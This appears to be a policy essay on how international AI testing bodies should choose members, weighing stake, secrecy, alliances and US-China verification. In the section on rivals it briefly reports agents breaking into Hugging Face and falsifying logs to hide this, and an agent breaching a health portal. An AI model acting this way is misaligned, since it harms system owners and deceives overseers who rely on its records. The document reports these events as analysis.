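Political philosophers have a different argument, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* traces the idea to Roman law, and its modern use is often credited to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Because it starts from what could happen to people, rather than from what a state could do, as Canada's principle did, it is the natural philosophical basis for treating exposure as a stake.

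The main objection to the principle of including everyone affected by a decision is that it lets in almost everyone. Dahl thought the principle was probably the best general one available, yet he also quoted a friend from Latin America who suggested, half-seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Robert Goodin's 2007 paper *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* argued that the principle gives a vote to everyone a decision might possibly affect, which could mean everyone in the world. Goodin accepted this conclusion, which Dahl had found troubling.

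Goodin had a good reason for including people who are only possibly affected. Who is actually affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote, so nobody can use the outcome to draw up the list of voters.

AI testing has a similar circular problem. Suppose a testing body has to decide whether to examine a model's safeguards in Swahili. The decision makes a large difference to Swahili speakers only if the safeguards fail. But nobody knows whether they fail until someone runs the test, so the body can't wait for proof of harm before deciding whether Kenya has a claim to be heard.

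Goodin (2011) later held, in *Democratically Binding*, that an ideal democracy would not limit who votes but would still need some limits on what they vote on. Someone who accepts his view could let every state take part and still keep certain matters, such as a company's trade secrets, outside the body's authority.

Another reply to the objection is that everyone can have a vote without having an equal vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) proposes that power "in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is the difference the available options would make to how well their life goes, not how strongly they feel about the decision.

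They support the proposal with a theorem about voting. Take two options, x and y, and let I(x) stand for how well a person's interests are served under x. The person's vote then has the weight

weight = |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where f is a function that gives extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, then x wins exactly when the total of f(I(x)) across all voters is higher than the total of f(I(y)). The reason is simple: each voter adds to one side of the count precisely as much as they stand to gain from it.

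Weighting votes can change the result. Suppose three countries must choose between a testing programme in English only and one that covers more languages. Two countries would each lose one unit of benefit from the broader programme, because it would leave less money for other tests, and the third would gain five. For simplicity, each country counts as one voter, and the extra weight for the badly off is ignored. The English-only programme wins by two to one if votes are equal, but the broader programme wins by five to two if they are weighted, which leaves the three countries together three units better off.

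The theorem assumes someone knows the true stakes. Governments would have a strong incentive to overstate theirs, and a testing body has no neutral way to check. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss an alternative from Goodin and Tanasoca that might help. Everyone receives the same total voting power and can divide it among many decisions as they like. A country that used much of its voting power on the choice of test languages would have less left for choosing cybersecurity tests, so exaggerating its stake in one decision would reduce its influence over others.

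Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle is also hard to apply to states because it is about individuals. India has more than two hundred times as many people as Singapore, so if the average Indian and the average Singaporean had equal stakes, India would have more than two hundred times Singapore's weight. Few governments would accept such a ratio in a technical body, but a rule of one vote per state ignores population.

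### Seven countries, four lists

The table applies the four measures to the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India, Kenya, Singapore and the Netherlands. The hosting figures come from The Next Web and Data Party THU. The dependence figures come from Microsoft and, for China, from The Star. The other two columns are judgements.

| Country | Hosting: notable models, 2025 | Exposure to harm (judgement) | Dependence: working-age people using generative AI, early 2026 | Ability to contribute (judgement) |
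|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | Medium | 31.3% | High |
| China | 30 or 31 | Medium | 16.4% (weak data) | High |
| United Kingdom | 1 | Medium | 42.2% | High |
| India | None listed | High | Outside the top 25 | Medium |
| Kenya | None listed | High | Outside the top 25 | Low, except for languages |
| Singapore | None listed | Medium | 63.4% | High |
| Netherlands | None listed | Medium | 42.1% | Medium |

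Exposure here means how badly fraud, cyberattacks and failed safeguards would probably hurt a country, given its ability to cope. India and Kenya score high because both have very many people who pay by phone, many languages that developers may neglect, and fewer specialists per person to respond to problems. The United States would probably rank first by total financial losses.

On contribution, the American, British and Singaporean institutes have already led a joint test, and China has the Shanghai AI Lab. India could supply many languages. The Netherlands has money and skilled researchers, but takes part in the Network only through the EU. (The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, but this is a source of leverage and does not help anyone run a test.)

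The table has no exact dependence figures for India and Kenya because Microsoft's published ranking stops at 25th place, where Italy has 30.2%. Both countries are presumably below that.

To turn the scores into membership lists, someone has to choose a cut-off for each measure. These are fairly natural ones:

| Measure | Cut-off | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | At least ten notable models | United States, China |
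| Exposure | High | India, Kenya |
| Dependence | At least 40% | Singapore, United Kingdom, Netherlands |
| Ability to contribute | High | United States, China, United Kingdom, Singapore |

The first three lists have no country in common. Each of the seven countries qualifies under one or two measures, so a diplomat from any of them could sincerely argue that membership should depend on stake and then name a measure that admits their own country.

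The lists also depend on the cut-offs. If hosting required only one notable model, Britain would join the first list. If dependence required 30%, the United States would join the third. Counting users instead of percentages would make a bigger difference. China, India and the United States would lead, while Singapore, first by percentage, would drop towards the bottom. If India matches the Global South average of 15.4%, around 150 million of its nearly one billion working-age people use AI, roughly thirty times as many as in the Netherlands.

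None of the lists matches the Network's actual membership. The list based on ability to contribute comes closest, differing only in that it includes China and leaves out Kenya.

### When the most exposed countries have least to contribute

In this example, none of the most exposed countries are among those most able to contribute to testing, and there is a reason to expect a similar split more generally. Specialists who can evaluate a model's hacking abilities can often also help defend a hospital network, and money and computing power are useful for both jobs. A country with plenty of these resources can therefore offer more to a testing body and is less likely to suffer badly in an attack.

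This was less of a problem for the Canadian principle because its usual examples came from fields where interest and contribution went together. A major wheat exporter, for example, has a strong interest in world food policy and can also supply wheat. Policy Options' account of the principle includes both interest and assets but doesn't explain what to do when a country has a lot of one and little of the other. None of the seven countries would get a seat in the AI testing body if it required high scores on both exposure and contribution, but all except the Netherlands would if either were enough.

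The two traditions therefore conflict over how much weight a country like Kenya should have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give its people more because they have more to lose, while King's 1945 version of the functional principle would give Kenya less because it can do less. The first approach might produce a body that knows which tests it needs but lacks the staff to run them, and the second could produce one that runs excellent tests but overlooks failures that occur mainly in the languages of people it doesn't represent.

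The states with the most at stake are not always those that can contribute the most, but the two groups overlap. The United States can contribute more than any other country and is also an obvious target for attackers. Adan points out that countries in the Global South have experience with AI problems that richer countries meet less often, and that some have built up expertise by collecting and labelling the data that developers use for training. The overlap is clearest with languages. If a model's safeguards fail in Swahili, some of the people most at risk are also the best placed to find the failure. Kenya's contribution looks much larger when the body counts native speakers who can write and mark the tests, and not just money, computing power and AI researchers.

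## Why might governments test only with allies?

Governments might test only with allies because some tests require access to unreleased models or produce findings that could help an attacker. Governments share such secrets only with people they trust, and allies already have secure channels for doing so. This argument doesn't cover all testing, since a Kenyan specialist can write and mark questions in Swahili without seeing an unreleased model. Another reason is that a small group of like-minded governments will agree faster than a large mixed one, and on stricter rules. Someone could accept only part of this case, for instance by agreeing that test results are dangerous but doubting that an ally guards them better than a neutral country with good computer security.

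### Which test information needs to stay secret?

Thurnherr offers a way to sort test information by how sensitive it is. For each kind, she asks whether it contains a company's sensitive property, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the British and American institutes should share it with the Network. If either answer is yes, they should hold it back for now, though they might still give it to a particular ally. Unclear cases call for judgement. Her provisional results look like this:

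| Advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share with the Network by default | Lessons from running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; definitions of AI incidents; software for running tests |
| Decide case by case | Early research findings; forecasts of what future models will do; detailed evaluation methods; test results after a model's release |
| Keep from the Network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Test results before a model's release; access to unreleased models; detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies; model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training secrets |

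Test results for an unreleased model become less sensitive on the day the company releases it. Before then, a competitor or rival government could learn from them what is coming. Afterwards, outsiders can often run tests of their own. Much of the secrecy therefore lasts only weeks or months, and a body that wanted to include less trusted states could send them the results later. Methods stay sensitive for longer, because a technique that brings out one model's hacking ability may well work on the next one.

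British testing depends on the consent of AI companies, which have their own reasons to worry about who sees the results. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff of about 100 includes people from British intelligence agencies, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The institute tells the companies about the gaps so they can try to fix them. Until a gap is fixed, a description of it is useful to anyone who wants to exploit it. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that it had evaluated over 30 models and had mostly kept the results within government and the companies concerned.

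So the claim that testing produces secrets seems right, at least for part of the work. It is less clear that alliance is the best guide to who can keep them. Suppose, with invented figures, that each member of a group has a 2% chance of leaking a particular secret in a year, and that the leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* members is then

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 6% for three members and 18% for ten. This supports a small group, but not yet an allied one. Each member's risk depends on whether its government would pass the secret on deliberately, perhaps to its own developers, and on whether it could stop somebody from stealing it. Alliance is decent evidence about the government's intentions and poor evidence about its computer security. Even an experienced tester has work to do on the latter: in October 2026 the AI Security Institute described recent changes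 to the security of its own evaluations, along with what remained to be done.

Allies do have working arrangements for joint tests. In November 2024, the day before the San Francisco meeting began, the AI Security Institute published the results of a test that it and its American counterpart had run on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. But the Network's first joint exercise used a model that anyone could download. All ten governments in the Network were on good terms with Washington, and that evidently wasn't enough for all of them to test an unreleased model together.

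The secrecy argument therefore supports a much smaller group than the Network, perhaps only a pair. It is not a strong reason to keep a country out of the Network as it now operates, because members mostly exchange the kinds of information in the table's top row. Thurnherr's case for sharing that information might even favour adding members. She worries that developers could move to whichever country has the weakest standards, and a country with no part in writing the standards is an obvious candidate.

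### Amodei's coalition and Ryan's reply

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a much more ambitious plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants governments to require independent tests of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government could block a model that failed. He also wants democracies to form a coalition around these policies.

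Testing would be only one part of the coalition's work. Its members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. Pax Silica has roughly the same aim. Members would adopt compatible safety standards, and their regulators would learn from each other how to measure risks. They would share AI's economic benefits, help defend each other against hostile uses of AI, and refuse to use it for repression at home.

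Amodei would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and then admit less aligned countries willing to meet the coalition's standards. Hesitant governments would accept the rules to get the chips and trade on offer. Ideally, every country would eventually join. If some never did, the democracies would still be well placed to contain them.

Countries can get much of the benefit of a testing agreement without joining it, and Amodei's plan addresses this weakness. If British and American testers find a dangerous flaw in Claude and Anthropic fixes it, people in Brazil are safer too, even if Brazil isn't a member. Since governments can withhold chips from non-members but not this added safety, combining testing with access to chips gives countries a reason to join that testing alone would not.

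The offer is least likely to work on China, the country whose absence matters most. China has a large AI industry despite American export controls, and to join, it would have to change how it governs its own people as well as how it tests models. Denying it chips might slow its developers down, which Amodei thinks is very valuable, but it wouldn't show whether their models are safe. A global pause in AI development, which Anthropic itself called for again that same month according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), would need China's agreement.

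It is also worth asking which parts of the plan need to exclude anyone. Amodei's case for coordinating tests is that it makes regulation more effective and less burdensome for companies, which is just as true of coordination with a non-democracy. His reasons for keeping rivals out come from military power and repression. He could consistently keep chips and defence inside the coalition while letting outsiders help write the testing standards. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from restrictions on them. That does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people without the same interest.)

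Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, agrees with Amodei about the danger and the need for binding rules, but thinks a coalition would struggle with verification and legitimacy. Verification means checking that developers follow the rules. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and those may lie outside the group of governments that already trust each other. Ryan thinks the rules are legitimate only if the countries expected to follow them have helped to shape them. He points out that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyber defences leave many of them badly exposed.

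Ryan's main precedent is the nuclear age, when governments formed alliances but also created the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system for rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin a process on verifying frontier AI, with the most exposed states playing a central role in setting standards. A body with wider support than any one coalition would have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

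Ryan's point about verification is strong. An allied body can test every American model carefully and learn nothing about a Chinese one that its developer keeps private. But admitting a country doesn't guarantee access to its laboratories either. Ryan raises a version of this objection himself when he notes that negotiators spent a decade on a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, only for the talks to collapse in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that a broad body would get them, especially since most of the leading AI developers are now in the United States. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and Ryan does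 not explain how a UN-backed body could get the power to restrict American models without American consent.

The argument from legitimacy is harder to assess. Ryan thinks states that had no part in writing the rules are unlikely to cooperate, which is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it in the case of AI. Even a small country without AI developers could offer cooperation of some value, since it might be asked to report incidents or turn away a company trying to escape regulation.

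Amodei and Ryan agree more than the titles of their essays suggest, because both would like nearly every country to take part eventually. They disagree largely about the order. Amodei would have democracies write the rules and then admit others, while Ryan would involve the others from the beginning. Political scientists have argued for decades about the same choice in trade and pollution policy.

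### Do small groups agree on stricter rules?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that governments can soften the commonly assumed trade-off between many members and demanding commitments by starting with the keenest states and adding others in sequence. They tested the idea on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements.

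*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) illustrates why governments might start with a few like-minded states, using the example of eleven states that pollute the same water. The states are ranked from the one that wants the strictest limit to the one that wants the loosest, and the members vote on a single limit for all of them. The limit that the middle member prefers wins. If all eleven join, that is the sixth state's choice. If only the five strictest join, it is the third state's, which is tougher. The founders can then admit the other states as they become willing to accept the tougher limit.

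An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to AI testing. Five states would accept testing rules with a strictness of up to 9, 8, 7, 3 and 2, where 0 means no testing. All members must follow the same rules and each has a veto, so the least willing member sets the level. The strictness is 2 if all five join, but 7 if only the first three do.

Which arrangement is better depends on where companies build frontier models. Let *s* be the share of frontier development that takes place in the two states outside the club, and assume that those states do no testing unless they join. The average strictness across all frontier development is then

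club of three = 7 × (1 − *s*)

all five = 2

The two are equal when *s* = 5/7, or about 71%.

| Share of frontier development outside the club | Club of three | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 2 |
| 34% | 4.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2 |
| 71% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 2 |

The AI Index counted 50 notable American models in 2025, 30 Chinese ones and eight from four other countries, which suggests that the second row is the most realistic. An allied club that included the United States but not China would leave out about 34% of these models and, on the toy numbers, would do much better than the full group. If the United States stayed out as well, the club would leave out 91% and do much worse.

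The result also depends on how strict a rule the reluctant states would accept. With 34% of development outside the allied group, the full group is better if its least willing member would accept a strictness above about 4.6 instead of 2. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for China, and governments are unlikely to find out without negotiating with it.

The example also treats every model as equally dangerous, assumes that all members keep their promises, and ignores leaks, which would count against the larger group. It further assumes that outsiders test nothing. If they would test on their own as strictly as they would agree to as members, the club can never do worse than the full group, because admitting them only lowers everyone else's standard. Several Chinese institutions already test models, so the comparison depends on how much more they would do as members.

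But averaging may be the wrong way to measure safety. If a single untested model could help someone cause a pandemic, safety depends on the least tested model anywhere. The club then scores 0 and the full group scores 2, even if only a little dangerous development happens outside the club. This is Ryan's argument in numbers, and it is most convincing for the worst dangers. For a danger like fraud, where each additional safe model prevents some harm, the average is the better measure.

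The result also depends heavily on the veto. If members voted by majority, the middle state would decide, so the full group would settle on 7 and the club on 8. The full group would then be better once more than 12.5% of development took place outside the club. But as Gilligan notes, a state that loses such a vote can refuse to sign, and the two reluctant states would have strong reason to refuse. The Network works by consensus, so for now the version with the veto fits it better.

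Gilligan objects to the assumption that all members must adopt identical rules. In his model, negotiators can set a different level for each country, so adding a reluctant state no longer lowers the level for the others, and the trade-off disappears. Suppose each of the five states in the example tests at its own maximum, with 34% of frontier development in the two states outside the club and the rest in the three club members, split evenly within each group. The full group then scores 6.1, while the club alone scores 5.3, even if its members can also set their own levels.

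The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community as members. They accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main chemicals and did not all have to cut consumption to the same level. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members, around 60% of the world's market economies at the time. It soon included India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world, and the founders did not exclude any country for being too protectionist.

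How far this helps with AI depends on the task. Evaluators need a common method to compare results, and a government that recognises another's test will want it to meet its own minimum. Identical rules make sense in both cases, so a reluctant member could lower the standard for everyone. But countries can use the same method and still differ in how many models they test and what happens to a model that fails. A wide group could agree on methods and leave these decisions to each government, though this would not prevent leaks.

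Studies of existing agreements don't settle whether adding members weakens an agreement. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, conclude that GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, became less effective at promoting trade between members as they gained members. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off is present when a large group first negotiates an agreement but expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. This is more encouraging for Amodei's order of events, since it suggests that a group could deepen its rules later, when its size would be less of an obstacle. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, think the choice between depth and participation is too simple, because an agreement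 can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. Trade is also an imperfect guide to AI safety, since governments can deny outsiders lower tariffs more easily than the benefits of a safer model.

### When Washington kept models from Britain

The events of 2026 show that Britain's access to unreleased models was less secure than its advantages would suggest. Britain has one of the world's best-funded testing institutes and a long history of sharing intelligence with the United States, so if being an ally secures access, it should be the clearest example.

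On 12 June the Trump administration barred everyone who was not a US national from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Chatham House. The ban made no exception for cyber defenders in allied countries, or even for foreign staff at American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later. The European Union had been offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). A South Korean official told MLex that American influence over releases had made the leading safety institutes uneasy.

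The evidence about September is more mixed. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, the director of Britain's institute, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. He added that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic's announcement also limited it to American organisations.

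The evidence for the White House's request to withhold new models from Britain comes from press reports. Politico broke the story on 24 September and attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. It cited two anonymous sources, a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government said publicly only that the institute was still working closely with American officials and the companies. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but the company did not publicly give the request as its reason for withholding Mythos 5.1.

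The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. Trump's spokespersons, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Rozen of Reuters. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the companies to "retain" pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes this passage. Narayan also confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

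"Retain" was a careful choice, because ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The one model Narayan named came from Google, while the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his speech supports the Telegraph's story but does not quite prove it. Better evidence came in November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Britain's institute had tested the underlying model before the release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

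The interruption seems to have been short, and it need not mean that Washington distrusted Britain. The senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, which suggests a delay more than a ban. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is consistent with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra if American testers went first.

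Even the ally with the strongest claim was not guaranteed timely access, and delay can do damage. A model that can find security flaws in American hospitals can find them in British ones, and a British tester who receives it late has less time to warn anyone.

Friendship with Washington may have helped Britain get its place back. The Telegraph reports that Narayan lobbied for the change, and NDTV Profit reports that he credited a meeting of ministers and technology executives with King Charles. Few governments on bad terms with Washington could arrange anything similar. But Britain also has testers whose findings the companies value, so it is unclear how much of its success was due to friendship and how much to skill. Other European allies had difficulty getting Mythos, which suggests that friendship alone does not help much.

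Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Members of an allied testing body would face the same uncertainty unless the United States gave them a firmer promise. An executive order of 2 June asks American companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. Washington could agree to reserve some of those days for allied institutes, so that Britain would know its turn in advance and not have to lobby for it.

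## Why might rivals need to test together?

The case for including rivals starts with access to their models. Rival states build some of the AI systems that matter, and those systems can do damage abroad when they fail. A testing body that excludes these states can't inspect their models before release. For example, a body made up of US allies has no access to Chinese laboratories.

China builds AI systems that matter, though they are somewhat behind American ones. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that the best Chinese model it had tested trailed the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI (2026) later found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025. President Trump claims a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If either estimate is right,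 American testers will usually find a dangerous ability in an American model first, which gives defenders some time to prepare. But the testers won't know how easily a criminal could use that ability in a particular Chinese model, because that depends on the model's safeguards.

There is also recent evidence that failures cross borders, mostly involving American systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a safety exercise in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames AI-based attacks on Chinese models, but China has just as good a reason to want American models tested.

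This gives each country an interest in the other's testing. Instead of testing together, each could test its own models and publish the results, but the other would have to take those results on trust. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China all have rules or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, and that such reports do not replace outside checks.

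### What American testers can do without China's consent

Outsiders can inspect some Chinese models, but not all of them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can download the model and run it privately. Several of the most capable Chinese models are open-weight, so the American government has been testing them without needing permission.

CAISI published its first evaluation of this kind in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran the weights themselves rather than use the company's online service. This matters because testing on a developer's own servers shows the developer the questions.

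The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn this way. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark, to make sure that a faulty setup wasn't holding the model back. It then used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, having committed itself to the list in advance so that it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. These are six of the nine:

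| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |

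To combine such scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and puts the abilities on a scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, then, DeepSeek would succeed about 7% of the time. The eight-month figure comes from looking back to see when American models had reached DeepSeek's level.

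DeepSeek's own report had put V4 about level with American models only two months old. In the table, V4 nearly keeps up on well-known public tests but falls well behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions developers are much less likely to have seen. This may explain why the two accounts differ. DeepSeek may have prepared V4 for the public tests, but the maths benchmarks are also too easy to show much of a gap, so the difference is not proof of dishonesty. It is still a reason for a government to want its own tests before relying on a rival's figures.

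Some results of this work would be hard for a joint body to adopt. A NIST evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, included a "CCP alignment score", and the September 2025 report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Beijing would presumably want a say in what counts as a failure before endorsing anything similar.

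### Where outside testing stops

Testers have worse access to a model when its weights aren't available. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate therefore came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and was less precise than usual.

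The results were still useful. On that benchmark, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and in one of ten attempts it completed all 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

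UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare what the models can do. But for someone choosing a model to help commit a crime, the gap between the American models and Kimi K3 is probably smaller than the scores suggest, because the public versions of the American models keep those safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards were no obstacle.

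The institutes published their findings a week after Kimi K3 went on sale and four days before its weights were due to be released. Moonshot could have reconsidered the release in those four days, but had no duty to. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them, so testers can then warn defenders but can't keep the model from attackers. This kind of testing also can't cover models that a company hasn't released, including those it uses internally, or the records of how the company trained them.

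The case for joint testing is therefore narrower than it first appears, and the benefits would be uneven. American testers can examine many of China's best models within weeks of release. Chinese testers can do the same with American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the most capable American models are closed, and Anthropic has at times limited access to its most capable models to American organisations. China would therefore gain a good deal more than the United States from a body that gave both sides early access, at least while Chinese developers keep publishing their weights. If they stopped, the United States would lose most of what it can now learn about Chinese models without China's cooperation.

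### What would the rivals do together?

Several proposals would bring the United States and China together, and they differ in how they choose the work. OpenAI's proposal begins with creating an institution. In May 2026, as Trump arrived in Beijing for talks with Xi Jinping, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company would support an American-led global body with China as a possible member. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that he compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested building it by linking CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes.

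The proposed body would resemble the present Network, with China added and the United States in charge. Lehane spoke of making AI systems safer and more resilient, but the report doesn't list the body's tasks or give a rule for deciding what China would see. The most important question is whether the body would set standards, carry out inspections, or both. The comparison with the atomic agency doesn't settle this, because that agency both sets safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. A Chinese official could help write AI standards without seeing an unreleased OpenAI model, but inspections could give that official access to one, since OpenAI would be among the companies inspected.

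David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Fox that the two countries might agree on cyber standards, since neither wants "rogue actors" to misuse AI, but that they still have to protect themselves from each other.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, begin with the tasks. They ask of each area of work whether cooperation could speed up AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give somebody an opportunity to do harm. They apply these questions to verification (ways of confirming claims about an AI system), protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared software and computing power) and evaluations. Their answers are roughly these:

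| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere? | Helps the rival in particular? | Exposes secrets? | Opportunity for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it confirms known facts | Little, if both sides already know the facts | Inspectors might see hardware and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable with the right topics | States may bend standards in their own favour |
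| Infrastructure | Possibly, but the effect may be small | Some, though both sides share it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power; tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Yes, if they share elicitation techniques | Yes, for subjects such as cyberattacks | Low for joint question sets, higher for joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluations. This is a problem for a testing body, whose main work is evaluations, but rivals could do some of that work together without exposing much. They could study how to detect whether a model has seen the test questions during training, or work on tests for false and biased content. Protocols include a common definition of an "AI incident" and a shared standard for protecting model weights.

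The ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and the study covers only the risks of cooperation, leaving the benefits to later work. This limits what a government can learn from it, since a task can be safe to share simply because it is unimportant. None of the researchers lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution, so the study is also better evidence of what Western experts would offer than of what China would accept.

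*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) partly fills that gap, since American and Chinese experts, among others, wrote it together. It selects tasks according to what the two governments could check, and turns broad aims into concrete claims that somebody can confirm or refute. For example, "this model is safe" is too vague to check, but "this training run used less than a stated amount of computing power" might be checkable.

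They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The United Nations brief gives examples that seem to fit: audits by an outside body, cryptographic records that are hard to falsify, and hardware that confirms what a developer has run. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both this paper and the 2025 study, so the two are not fully independent evidence for verification.

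Verification research could let each government believe the other's test results for an unreleased model, though it would not itself show what the model can do. Suppose a Chinese institute tests a model and reports that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. With a verifiable audit, American officials could confirm that the institute had run the agreed test on that model, perhaps without getting the model themselves. Such methods are at an early stage, but they are meant to solve a problem that outside testing leaves unsolved.

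In a much more drastic plan, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until developers can proceed safely. They make verification central because the two countries don't trust each other. Both rivals have to be members, since a halt that one of them ignored would mostly hold back the other.

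### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

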